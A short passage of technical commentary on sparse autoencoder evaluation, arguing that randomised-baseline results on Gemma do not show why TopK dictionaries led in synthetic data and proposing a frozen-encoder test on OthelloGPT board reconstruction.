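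TopK recovered far more features than its rivals in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, and it outperformed them again on SynthSAEBench. On Gemma, however, restricted TopK dictionaries scored close to the fully trained one, so the researchers attributed TopK's lead in their artificial data to the data's simplicity. Their evidence does not support this conclusion, because scores that cannot show that a dictionary has found real features in a language model also cannot show that TopK has failed to find them.

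Heap and colleagues randomised the network to test whether a score depends on what it learned, and Korznikov and colleagues did the same with the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues did not try their baselines on board games. Testing a frozen encoder on OthelloGPT would be particularly informative, because board reconstruction counts only latents that are at least 95% precise about a disc, and randomly chosen latents would probably rarely meet that standard.
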